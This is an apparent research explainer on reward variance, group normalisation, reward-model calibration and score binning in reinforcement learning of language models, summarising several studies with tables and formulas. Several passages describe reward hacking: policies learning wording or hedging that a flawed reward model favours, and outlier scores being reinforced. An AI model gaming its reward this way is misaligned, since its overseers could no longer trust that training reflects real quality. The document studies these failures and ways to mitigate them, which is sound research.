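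They also looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation tasks. In three of the tasks, many prompts had almost no reward variance and a low average reward. One of these was NarrativeQA, where the model has to answer questions about a passage. Before training, it often continued the passage instead, so its likely outputs had similarly low scores. Across prompts, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of the reward and the size of the change in reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for imitation.

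Those results could also be explained by the policy never happening to sample a good answer. Razin and colleagues ruled this out with small classification tasks, where they could compute the exact gradient over every possible label. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded one label, which for some examples was not among those the model had learned. On those examples, reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while imitation training reached it quickly.

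### A minimum training time

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, since the gradient could grow quickly after a few steps. In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues showed that it can't. When reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well, so the policy can't soon move to a place where the gradient is large. The time *t* that the policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward satisfies

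$$t \;\ge\; C \cdot \Big(\text{average over prompts of } \text{Var}(r)\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is that of the training reward across answers sampled from the starting policy. The gain can be in the proxy reward or the true reward. *C* depends on the size of the gain, the length of the answers, the KL penalty and the sensitivity of the logits to the parameters.

If the average variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold, and the actual time can be much longer. For a policy with a separate number for each answer, as in the 17 × 24 example, the paper proves a stronger lower limit that grows in proportion to 1/std.

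The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It also does not rule out that the sensitivity of the logits grows during training and makes up for the low variance.

### Accurate but slow

Razin and colleagues derive two consequences, both for policies with a separate number for each answer.

A perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than an almost completely inaccurate one. This can happen when the accurate model puts all the answers in the right order but keeps their scores within a tiny range, while the inaccurate one gives one good answer a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, in the wrong order. The inaccurate model ranks correctly only the pairs that contain the good answer. With *N* possible answers, those are 2/*N* of all pairs, or 0.2% if there are 1,000 answers. Yet with this model the policy moves quickly towards the good answer, as long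 as it already gives that answer sometimes, while the accurate model can take arbitrarily long to produce the same gain.

The theorem shows only that fast and slow reward models exist at almost every level of accuracy, not that accurate reward models tend to be bad for training. It also concerns early training, before reward hacking has had time to develop. For best-of-n selection, the same paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because selection uses only the order of the scores.

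A second consequence is that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose there are two good answers, X and Y, and two reward models. The first scores X as 1 and everything else as −1, and the second does the same for Y. If a policy produces X 20% of the time and Y 0.01% of the time, the reward variance is 0.64 under the first model and 0.0004 under the second. For a policy that produces Y 20% of the time and X 0.01% of the time, the variances swap. A benchmark that gives reward models a single ranking for all policies can't reflect this difference.

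### Testing the theory

Razin and colleagues tested the first consequence with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward, and trained five reward models on answer pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. In each training set, the policy wrote the pairs for a different share of the prompts, and the remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by other models. They made a sixth reward by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which left the ranking of answers to each prompt unchanged.

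They put all the rewards on one scale by dividing each by its standard deviation over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. The total variance of each reward is then about 1, so the reward variance in the table is roughly the share of the total that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
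|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was trained with RLOO, which computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the mean score of the other answers to the same prompt from its own score. With two answers per prompt, the advantage was the difference between their scores.

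Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one trained reward model even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. This lead disappeared with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall because of reward hacking. Training on the accurate rewards also changed the policy less, as measured by KL divergence, for the same level of true reward.

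After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83 across the six reward models. Averaging variance with accuracy raised it to 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's answers and −0.51 on the UltraFeedback answers. These correlations are negative largely because the experiment included a reward with perfect accuracy and deliberately low variance.

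Six reward models are few, and the result for Pythia-2.8B was the strongest of several. The paper's appendix repeats the experiment with Pythia-1B:

| Set-up | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and true gain | Variance plus accuracy, and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
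| Pythia-1B, first trained to imitate UltraFeedback answers | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Reward variance consistently predicts how fast the proxy reward rises, which is what the theory is about. On its own, it predicts the true gain much less well. In the last set-up, the five trained reward models had almost the same variance (0.69 to 0.76), so variance could explain little of the difference between them.

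### High variance and low accuracy

RM-Gemma-2B, a public reward model, shows why variance isn't enough. Razin and colleagues compared it with three others, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. These are the results for Pythia-2.8B after two epochs:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.419 | 72.0% | 0.331 | 0.140 |
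| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.518 | 73.5% | 0.288 | 0.167 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.527 | 74.1% | 0.384 | 0.131 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.540 | 64.3% | 0.583 | 0.094 |

Of the four reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest gain in proxy reward but the smallest gain in true reward. A developer who looked only at the training curve would have chosen the worst of them. High variance makes a policy change quickly, but the reward model's accuracy determines how much of that change is useful.

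The same experiments support the second consequence. Of the four reward models, RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest true gain for one version of Llama-3.2-1B (0.320) and the smallest for another (0.097), where GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produced the largest. These two reward models were about equally accurate on both versions, and each time the one with the higher variance produced the larger gain. But with GRPO instead of RLOO, all four reward models did about equally well on the first version, so the reversal may depend on the algorithm.

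### When all the answers are right, or all are wrong

If a verifier accepts a share *q* of the answers, the reward variance is *q*(1 − *q*), the square of the standard deviation σ in the earlier formulas. The variance is highest when the verifier accepts half the answers and falls to zero as *q* approaches 0 or 1. When variance is low, training produces more unanimous groups, in which every sampled answer gets the same verdict and every advantage is zero. A group of *G* answers is unanimous with probability *q*<sup>G</sup> + (1 − *q*)<sup>G</sup>.

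| Share of answers accepted | Reward variance | Unanimous groups of 8 | Unanimous groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 92% | 85% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 43% | 19% |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | less than 0.1% |

If the verifier is accurate, a group of eight right answers wastes little except computing time, because the policy can already solve the problem. A group of eight wrong answers is worse, because the policy gets no training signal from a problem it can't solve. Sampling more answers makes a group with both right and wrong answers more likely, but it doesn't help on a problem that the policy never solves.

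A group of answers that all get the same reward can still change the policy if the trainer uses a KL penalty or a bonus for varied answers. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts from the training of language-model agents into six equal-sized bins by reward variance. The gradient from the task reward grew with the variance, but the gradient from the penalty and the bonus was about the same in all six bins. In the lowest-variance bin, these two terms made up most of the update, although neither depends on what the prompt asks. Wang and colleagues argue that this pushes a policy towards stock reasoning that looks varied but hardly depends on the prompt.

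### Making the scores vary

One remedy is to start with imitation training, so that the policy gives at least some good answers before reinforcement learning begins. Razin and colleagues found in 2023 that reinforcement learning on NarrativeQA reached a reward of 0.10 on its own and 0.54 after imitation training. As alternatives to imitation, they tried raising the learning rate by up to 1,000 times, making the sampling more random and adding a bonus for varied answers, but none of these raised the reward above 0.10.

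After an imitation phase with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the example prompts, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full phase. This fits the idea that imitation helps partly by creating reward variance, since so few examples could hardly have taught the whole task. These were small models from before 2023, though, and most current models have already had extensive imitation training.

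Developers can also choose prompts of medium difficulty, for which a verifier's scores vary most. At every training step, Wang and colleagues rank the prompts by the variance of their sampled rewards and keep the top ones until these account for a chosen share of the total variance. Suppose a policy solves four problems 50%, 25%, 5% and 1% of the time, giving reward variances of 0.25, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. If the chosen share is 80%, only the first two problems stay in the update. Wang and colleagues report that this method improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding.

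Selecting prompts by reward variance has two drawbacks. It sets aside the hardest prompts until the policy improves on them by training on other prompts. It also can't distinguish useful variation from noise. A verifier that accepts half of all answers at random gives the maximum variance of 0.25 on every prompt, even though its J is zero.

A third option is partial credit, which can give different scores to answers that would otherwise all score zero. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends imitation training first, then partial credit if the reward stays at zero. But partial credit can also hinder a policy's improvement.

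### Which errors slow training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors by their effect on the policy gradient. In the simplest version of their model, the logit of each answer moves at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

An answer therefore gains most if it scores above the policy's average and the policy already gives it often. This leads to five cases:

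| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A wrong score that stays below the policy's average | Little harm, unless the answer is the best one |
| A wrong score for an answer the policy almost never gives | Little effect |
| A very high score for a bad answer | Reward hacking |
| A middling score for a bad answer that is more common than the best one | Slower training |
| A low score for a mediocre answer that is more common than the best one | Faster training |

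Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, while a mediocre answer has a true reward of 0.8 and a probability of 60%. The remaining 39 answers each have a true reward of −1 and a probability of 1%, so the average reward is 0.10. The push on the best answer is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, and the push on the mediocre one is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, which is 47 times as large. Because probabilities must sum to one, the larger push on the mediocre answer makes the best answer less likely. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98, and only the best answer gets an upward push.

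Shang and colleagues prove that if the best answer starts out rare enough, training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer than training on the wrong one. The initial reward variance here is 0.77 with the true reward and only 0.04 with the wrong one, which would predict faster training on the true reward. The delay comes later, when the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time. Almost all its scores are then equal, so the variance falls close to zero. Developers should therefore measure reward variance both before and during training.

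The proof treats the answers as unrelated. If the best answer resembles the mediocre one, making the mediocre one more likely can help the policy find the best one, and giving the mediocre one a low score could do harm. The result about rare answers holds only if an answer's initial probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. In a long training run, an answer that was rare at first can still matter if its score is far too high.

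Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only if the answer satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy could end up learning only that one from partial credit, but could learn both from the strict reward. In other cases with one easy constraint, the policy learned both quickly from partial credit and failed with the strict reward. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. If fully correct answers almost never occur, starting with partial credit and switching to the strict reward later can work better than using the strict reward throughout.

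They also used the theory to adjust ranking accuracy so that it ignores a misranked pair if the worse answer scores below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to reinforce that answer. They trained four policies with 13 reward models each, and the adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Its rank correlation with that gain was still below 0.4 for every policy and sometimes negative.

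## What happens when near-equal scores are normalised

Low reward variance slows training under the plain policy gradient. Group normalisation prevents this by rescaling every group's scores to the same spread, but it also magnifies meaningless differences. Suppose a reward model scores four answers 0.501, 0.500, 0.499 and 0.500. The mean is 0.500 and the standard deviation is 0.0007, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give the same advantages. If the four answers are equally good and the third decimal place depends on punctuation, training pushes the policy towards that punctuation as strongly as it would towards a much better answer.

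Training code usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 lowers the top advantage here only to 1.24, but a constant of 0.01 would lower it to 0.09.

### When the spread is mostly noise

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves that a fixed error in the scores changes the advantages more as the group's spread shrinks. If the second answer's score rises by 0.001, its advantage goes from 0 to 0.002 in the group that runs from 0 to 1, and from 0 to 0.90 in the narrow group.

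Whether this matters depends on how reliable the small differences are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as true quality plus noise, *r*<sub>i</sub> = *f*<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>, where the noise has variance τ². The variance of a group's scores is then about Var(*f*) + τ², and the share of it that comes from noise is

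$$\frac{\tau^2}{\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

Suppose a batch has two prompts and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on both:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true quality | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Share of the variance that is noise | 3% | 96% |
| Share of the batch's squared advantages, without division | 97% | 3% |
| Share of the batch's squared advantages, with division | 50% | 50% |

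Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges signal and noise equally within a prompt, so their ratio stays the same, but it changes how much each prompt counts in the batch. Noise makes up 5% of the batch's squared advantages without the division and 49% with it.

The division helps if prompt B's scores are close together but reliable. If the noise on B had a standard deviation of only 0.0017, B's advantages would be as reliable as A's, but without the division B would make up only 0.1% of the total.

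Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a Bradley-Terry reward model. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction following, was 48.7% with standard GRPO and 52.6% without the division by the standard deviation. On creative-writing prompts from another benchmark, removing the division raised the win rate from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The team repeated the comparison with two rewards that also favoured variety, and removing the division improved five of the six win rates. Removing it also changes the size of the updates, so some of the gain may come from the changed balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

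On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation made little difference. If a group of eight answers includes both right and wrong ones, the standard deviation of its rewards is between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division can't enlarge the reward differences in one such group much more than in another.

Wang and colleagues state the gradient bound from the previous section for advantages computed by subtracting only the mean reward. Dividing by the standard deviation as well cancels the factor that shrinks with the reward variance, so a prompt with near-equal scores can still produce a large gradient, even if it contains little information. In their experiments with language-model agents, prompts with almost no reward variance still gave substantial task gradients. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they also sorted the prompts by reward variance and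 trained a separate policy on each quarter. The policy trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1% of the puzzles, compared with 11.0% for the lowest-variance quarter.

### One vote among 40

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found a case where averaging, which normally reduces noise, made normalisation riskier. They trained models to recommend films, books or music in reply to requests on Reddit. Many requests had answers from several people, who usually suggested different titles. The policy wrote eight lists per request, and training compared them one position at a time.

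One possible reward for a title is the share of people who suggested it. Suppose 40 people answered, one list has a title that a single person suggested, and the other seven lists have titles that nobody suggested. The rewards are 0.025 and seven zeros. After normalisation, the suggested title gets an advantage of +2.47. (This is a little below the +2.65 for a lone acceptance earlier because the paper divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance.) A title that all 40 people suggested would have a reward of 1 but the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the single vote's reward 40 times as much.

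With this reward and no control on list length, training of Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps. The KL divergence from the starting policy rose from 0.6 to 47, and the answers grew from 150 tokens to more than 400. A run that used the same normalisation but scored each list against one randomly chosen person stayed stable. The averaged reward's recall also stayed stable when Li, Jiang and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, although the KL divergence sometimes spiked.

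But on Qwen3.5-2B, with a control on list length, two of three runs with the averaged reward stayed stable, and the third had one brief spike. The policies were as good as those trained with the paper's recommended reward, which gives 1 to any title that anyone suggested and 0 to the rest. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore call the 40-fold amplification a worst case.

One reason it did so little harm is that most titles had only one supporter. At the start of training, the averaged reward and the recommended one could differ by more than a constant factor in only 5.8% of comparisons, and normalisation made them practically the same in the rest. The recommended reward also deliberately treats one vote like 40, because an unusual suggestion can be a good one. Amplifying a small difference is harmful only if the difference is not important enough to justify the added weight.

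Li, Jiang and colleagues did find that group normalisation could do harm. They averaged the reward over one, two, four or all of the people who had answered, and sampled requests with many answers more often. With one fixed scale for all groups, the share of people's suggestions that the policy found rose steadily from 23.5% to 24.9% as they averaged over more people. With group normalisation, it rose from 24.0% to 24.7% with four people, then fell to 23.7% with all of them. They suggest that averaging over more people creates smaller reward differences, which the division then enlarges.

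### Equally good answers with different scores

A reward model can rank every better answer above every worse one and still give different scores to equally good answers. Normalisation can then enlarge these meaningless differences. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) calls reward models that score equally good answers differently "oversensitive". In one example from the paper, the prompt was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Farah's score was slightly below that of a player who won nothing that year.

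Suppose a group contains Djokovic, Farah and three other winners whom Skywork V1 scored at −1.7, −8.2 and −15.4. All five answers are correct, so a perfect verifier would give each an advantage of zero. With Skywork's scores, Djokovic gets +1.09 and Farah gets −1.40.

Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two abilities separately. For answers *a* and *b* to the same prompt, let *u* be the true quality, *r* the score and ε a gap small enough to count as a tie:

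$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{specificity} = 1 - P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| > \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Discriminative ability is how often a better answer clearly outscores a worse one, and specificity is how often equally good answers tie. If ε is zero and every possible pair counts, ordinary accuracy is a weighted average of the two. But most benchmarks contain only pairs with a better and a worse answer, so they measure only discriminative ability.

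To show how far the two can diverge, they assume that quality comes in whole steps and that the score is

$$r(y) = s\,u(y) + d + \eta(y), \qquad |\eta(y)| < \frac{s}{2}$$

Here *s* is the score difference that one step of quality makes, *d* is a constant, and η is an error that depends on the answer. Two errors together can never outweigh a full step, so every better answer scores higher and discriminative ability is perfect when ε is zero. If η is spread evenly over its range and ε is measured in units of *s*, they prove that for answers one step apart

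$$\text{discriminative ability} = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$$

When ε is zero, specificity is zero. When ε is 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5% and specificity is 19%. The average of these two measures is highest, at 5/6, when ε is two thirds of a step.

The error η is a fixed function of the answer, so averaging more samples doesn't remove it. A policy can learn which wording raises η, and once most answers in a group are equally good, the differences in their rewards come only from η.

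### Turning scores into bins

Under the same assumptions, a threshold halfway between two quality levels makes both measures perfect. Every answer above it gets 1 and every answer below it gets 0. But if the threshold runs through the middle of a quality level, it gives different scores to the two answers in half of the pairs whose answers are equally good.

Nobody knows where the thresholds should be for a real reward model, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the model's own uncertainty. They use Monte Carlo dropout, which scores an answer several times while randomly switching off a small part of the network. Their method has four steps:

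1. Score each answer four times with 2% dropout, and take the standard deviation of the four scores as its uncertainty.
2. For each pair of answers, calculate the probability that their scores really differ by less than a chosen gap Δ, assuming normally distributed errors.
3. Group the answers into bins so that this probability exceeds a chosen minimum for every pair in a bin.
4. Replace the scores with whole numbers in the order of the bins' average scores.

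For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and the minimum probability is 0.8. Two answers that each have an uncertainty of 3 can share a bin if their scores are 5 points apart, which gives a probability of 0.88, but not if they are 7 points apart, which gives 0.76. Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and the minimum probability using just 13 handwritten prompts.

They tested the method on RewardBench 2 prompts that have several correct answers. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and treated gaps of up to 0.1 as ties. The last column shows how often all the correct answers outscored every wrong one. All figures are in per cent, before and after binning:

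| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All correct answers on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

Binning improved specificity for every reward model, but the last column shows how much it can worsen results on another test. A single tie between a correct answer and a wrong one is enough to fail that test, and binning creates many such ties.

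Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the results of training. Viswanathan and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original and the binned scores of all four reward models. They tried a weak and a strong KL penalty, with three runs per setting. Here are the average scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, with standard deviations. The policy scored 47.2 before training.

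| Reward model | Weak penalty, original | Weak penalty, binned | Strong penalty, original | Strong penalty, binned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

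Across 24 comparisons on three benchmarks, binning was better by more than one standard deviation in ten and significantly worse in none. With three runs per setting, this is a weak test. Skywork V2's average fell by 18 points under the strong penalty, which doesn't count as significantly worse only because one failed run made the standard deviation so large. Binning did more to protect the policy from a poor reward than to improve on a good one. On MATH, the biggest gains were with ArmoRM, where training on the original scores often failed.

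A more controlled experiment fits this reading. Its reward models were trained on data in which 80% of the pairs rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" when the answers were otherwise equally correct. Policies trained on the original scores hedged constantly and followed instructions less well. Policies trained on binned scores hedged less and kept their ability to follow instructions.

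Binning makes sense when a policy can learn to exploit the detail in the scores. This is consistent with the earlier result that a policy learns faster from graded scores than from verdicts when the two classes overlap. That result assumed random errors, which average out over many answers, so the extra detail is useful. When quality varies continuously, there are no clean levels to find, and binning removes some real differences.

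### Comparing the fixes

Suppose a batch consists of just the two groups from the start of this section. The table gives the advantage of the top answer in each:

| Method | Scores 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | Scores 0.501, 0.500, 0.499, 0.500 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Don't divide | +0.50 | +0.001 |
| Divide by the whole batch's standard deviation | +2.00 | +0.004 |
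| Skip low-variance prompts | +1.41 | no update |
| Put scores less than 0.01 apart in one bin | +1.41 | 0 |

The simplest fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the advantages. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan vehicle movements, explains that removing the division without compensation lets the KL penalty dominate. To compensate, the paper multiplies all the advantages by a fixed constant.

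Dropping the division also gives hard problems less weight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the standard deviation σ of its rewards when the trainer divides by σ, and to σ² otherwise. Compared with an evenly split prompt, a prompt with one correct answer out of eight therefore gets 66% of the weight with the division and 44% without it. In a simulation with 6,000 simple prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled.

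The choice can matter a great deal. In the agent experiments of Wang and colleagues, GRPO and Dr. GRPO performed about equally on three tasks, but on FrozenLake, a navigation game that rewards only reaching the goal, GRPO peaked at 70.9% and Dr. GRPO at 23.2%. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss weights long answers, so dividing by the standard deviation may not explain the whole difference.

Scaling over the whole batch keeps the overall size of the updates steady without magnifying small score differences within a group, but a few prompts with very widely spread scores can dominate the batch. In the recommender study, which used rewards of 0 or 1, scaling within each group beat batch scaling by 0.7 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and made no clear difference for the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models. So there is little reason to abandon group scaling when rewards are only 0 or 1.

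DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards only groups whose standard deviation is exactly zero, so it would keep the group with scores from 0.499 to 0.501. Wang and colleagues' method ranks prompts by variance and would usually drop that group. With GRPO, their method raised the peak success rate on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on FrozenLake by 3 points. The average gain over four tasks was just over 2 points with GRPO and under 1 point with Dr. GRPO. One would expect the smaller gain with Dr. GRPO if part of the benefit comes from removing groups whose score differences the division would have enlarged.

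Skipping low-variance prompts works best when some prompts have much higher reward variance than others. Wang and colleagues suggest checking this before training by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' reward variances by the mean of those variances. The ratio was above 1.1 in two settings where skipping helped and 0.33 in one where it hurt. Skipping stopped helping on FrozenLake when 80% or more of the moves were random, because high variance then reflected luck.

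**Binning** is the only fix that also removes small differences inside a group with a wide overall spread, such as the gap between two good answers when a third is clearly bad. The other fixes change the weight of the whole group. Binning requires choosing a gap size for each reward model, and it slowed training by about 13% in the tests of Viswanathan and colleagues. They still normalised the scores after binning, which scales any remaining difference up to full strength. If a bin boundary fell between 0.501 and 0.500, the top answer would get an advantage of +1.73, more than before binning.

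## Extreme scores and poor calibration

Normalisation exaggerates tiny score differences, and a single huge score also distorts it. An answer that scores far above the rest of its group raises the mean, so good answers can fall below average. It also increases the standard deviation, so the differences among the other answers almost vanish after normalisation.

### How scores become extreme

The Bradley-Terry loss shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores grows, but it never reaches zero. It is 0.007 when the chosen answer scores 5 points higher and 0.00005 when it scores 10 points higher. Training on a correctly ranked pair therefore keeps widening the gap, and nothing in the loss limits how large the scores can get.

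Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, traced where this growth comes from. A reward model usually computes its score from a weight vector *w* and the hidden state *h*, the list of numbers with which the network represents the prompt and answer:

$$r = w \cdot h = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi$$

Here ψ is the angle between *w* and the hidden state *h*. In the Llama and Qwen reward models, the length of *w* stayed near its starting value of 1, but the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers kept growing, with a long tail of very large values. With the ordinary loss, the typical length of *h* also changed on answers from unfamiliar models. A policy in training also produces unfamiliar answers, so some may score very high just because their hidden states are long.

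The score from a judge that predicts YES or NO is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. It is the sigmoid of the difference between two raw token scores, and training keeps widening this difference as well. A difference of 5 gives a probability of 0.993, and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995. Real differences between good answers then change the score only in the third decimal place, and a mistake can be almost as large as the full range from 0 to 1.

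### One wrong answer that scores 10

Suppose a group of eight answers contains four correct ones that score 1, three wrong ones that score 0 and a fourth wrong one that scores 10. The reward scores the correct answer higher in 12 of the 16 correct–incorrect pairs, so its AUC is 0.75. The mean score is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 3.15.

| Answers | Score | Advantage | Score clipped to 0–1 | Advantage |
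|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct | 1 | −0.24 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Three wrong | 0 | −0.56 | 0 | −1.29 |
| One wrong | 10 | +2.62 | 1 | +0.77 |

Every correct answer gets a negative advantage. For the simple policy in the earlier examples, one update with a step of 0.1 lowers the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 48.6% and raises the outlier's probability from 12.5% to 16.2%. With clipped scores, the same update raises the chance of a correct answer to 53.8%, close to the 55% a perfect verifier would give.

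The AUC would be 0.75 for any outlier score above 1, but the correct answers would fall below the mean only if the outlier scored more than 4. The same AUC can therefore come from a harmless ranking error or from one that reverses the update.

Dividing by the standard deviation limits the outlier's advantage to at most √7, or 2.65, in a group of eight, but it also shrinks the differences between the other answers' advantages. If the outlier scored 100, the advantages of the correct answers and the three ordinary wrong ones would differ by only 0.03, compared with 2.07 after clipping. Without the division, the outlier's advantage is +8.25 at its original score and grows as that score rises.

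Clipping the scores lets training reinforce correct answers again and distinguish them from the ordinary wrong ones. But training still reinforces the outlier as strongly as a correct answer, so the policy keeps learning to produce it. No adjustment that preserves the order of the scores can put the outlier below the correct answers. Clipping also removes any meaningful differences between scores above the limit.

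Clipping to a fixed range works poorly for Bradley-Terry scores, because their level can differ from prompt to prompt. If all the answers to a prompt score between 5 and 9, clipping to the range from 0 to 1 gives them all the same score of 1.

Scores between 0 and 1 can still contain outliers. If a cautious judge gives the four correct answers 0.20, three wrong ones 0.10 and the last wrong one 0.99, the correct answers get normalized scores of −0.22 and the outlier gets +2.61, almost the same as before.

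### Bounded rewards

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the hard limit with a smooth one. Its method, Preference As Reward, compares each answer's score *r* with the scores of *M* reference answers to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each term is the reward model's probability that the new answer is preferred to that reference answer. The reward therefore stays between 0 and 1, and adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change it. The sigmoid is steepest where an answer and its reference have equal scores, and it flattens as it approaches 1, so further increases in an already high score add less and less reward.

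With a single reference answer that scores 0, the scores of 1, 0 and 10 in the example become 0.73, 0.50 and 1.00. The correct answers then get an advantage of +0.33, so the policy produces them more often. The outlier gets an advantage of +1.99, six times as much, whereas hard clipping would have made the two advantages equal.

Flattening works best without group normalisation. Once the policy's answers score 5 to 8 points above the references, all their rewards lie between 0.993 and 0.9997, so the plain policy gradient does little to push the policy towards more extreme scores. Dividing by the group's standard deviation widens that range again and restores much of the push.

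### Limiting the growth of the scores

Another option is to change how the reward model learns. Hong and colleagues add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss for a batch of *B* pairs, which contains 2*B* scores:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{2B} r_i\right)^2$$

They call this batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. They say it pushes back on each score in proportion to its size, but differentiating the formula shows that the push is the same for every score and proportional to the batch mean. A score of +10 and one of −10 cancel, so together they add nothing to the penalty. The penalty did reduce the spread in the lengths of the hidden states in their experiments, but their derivation doesn't explain why.

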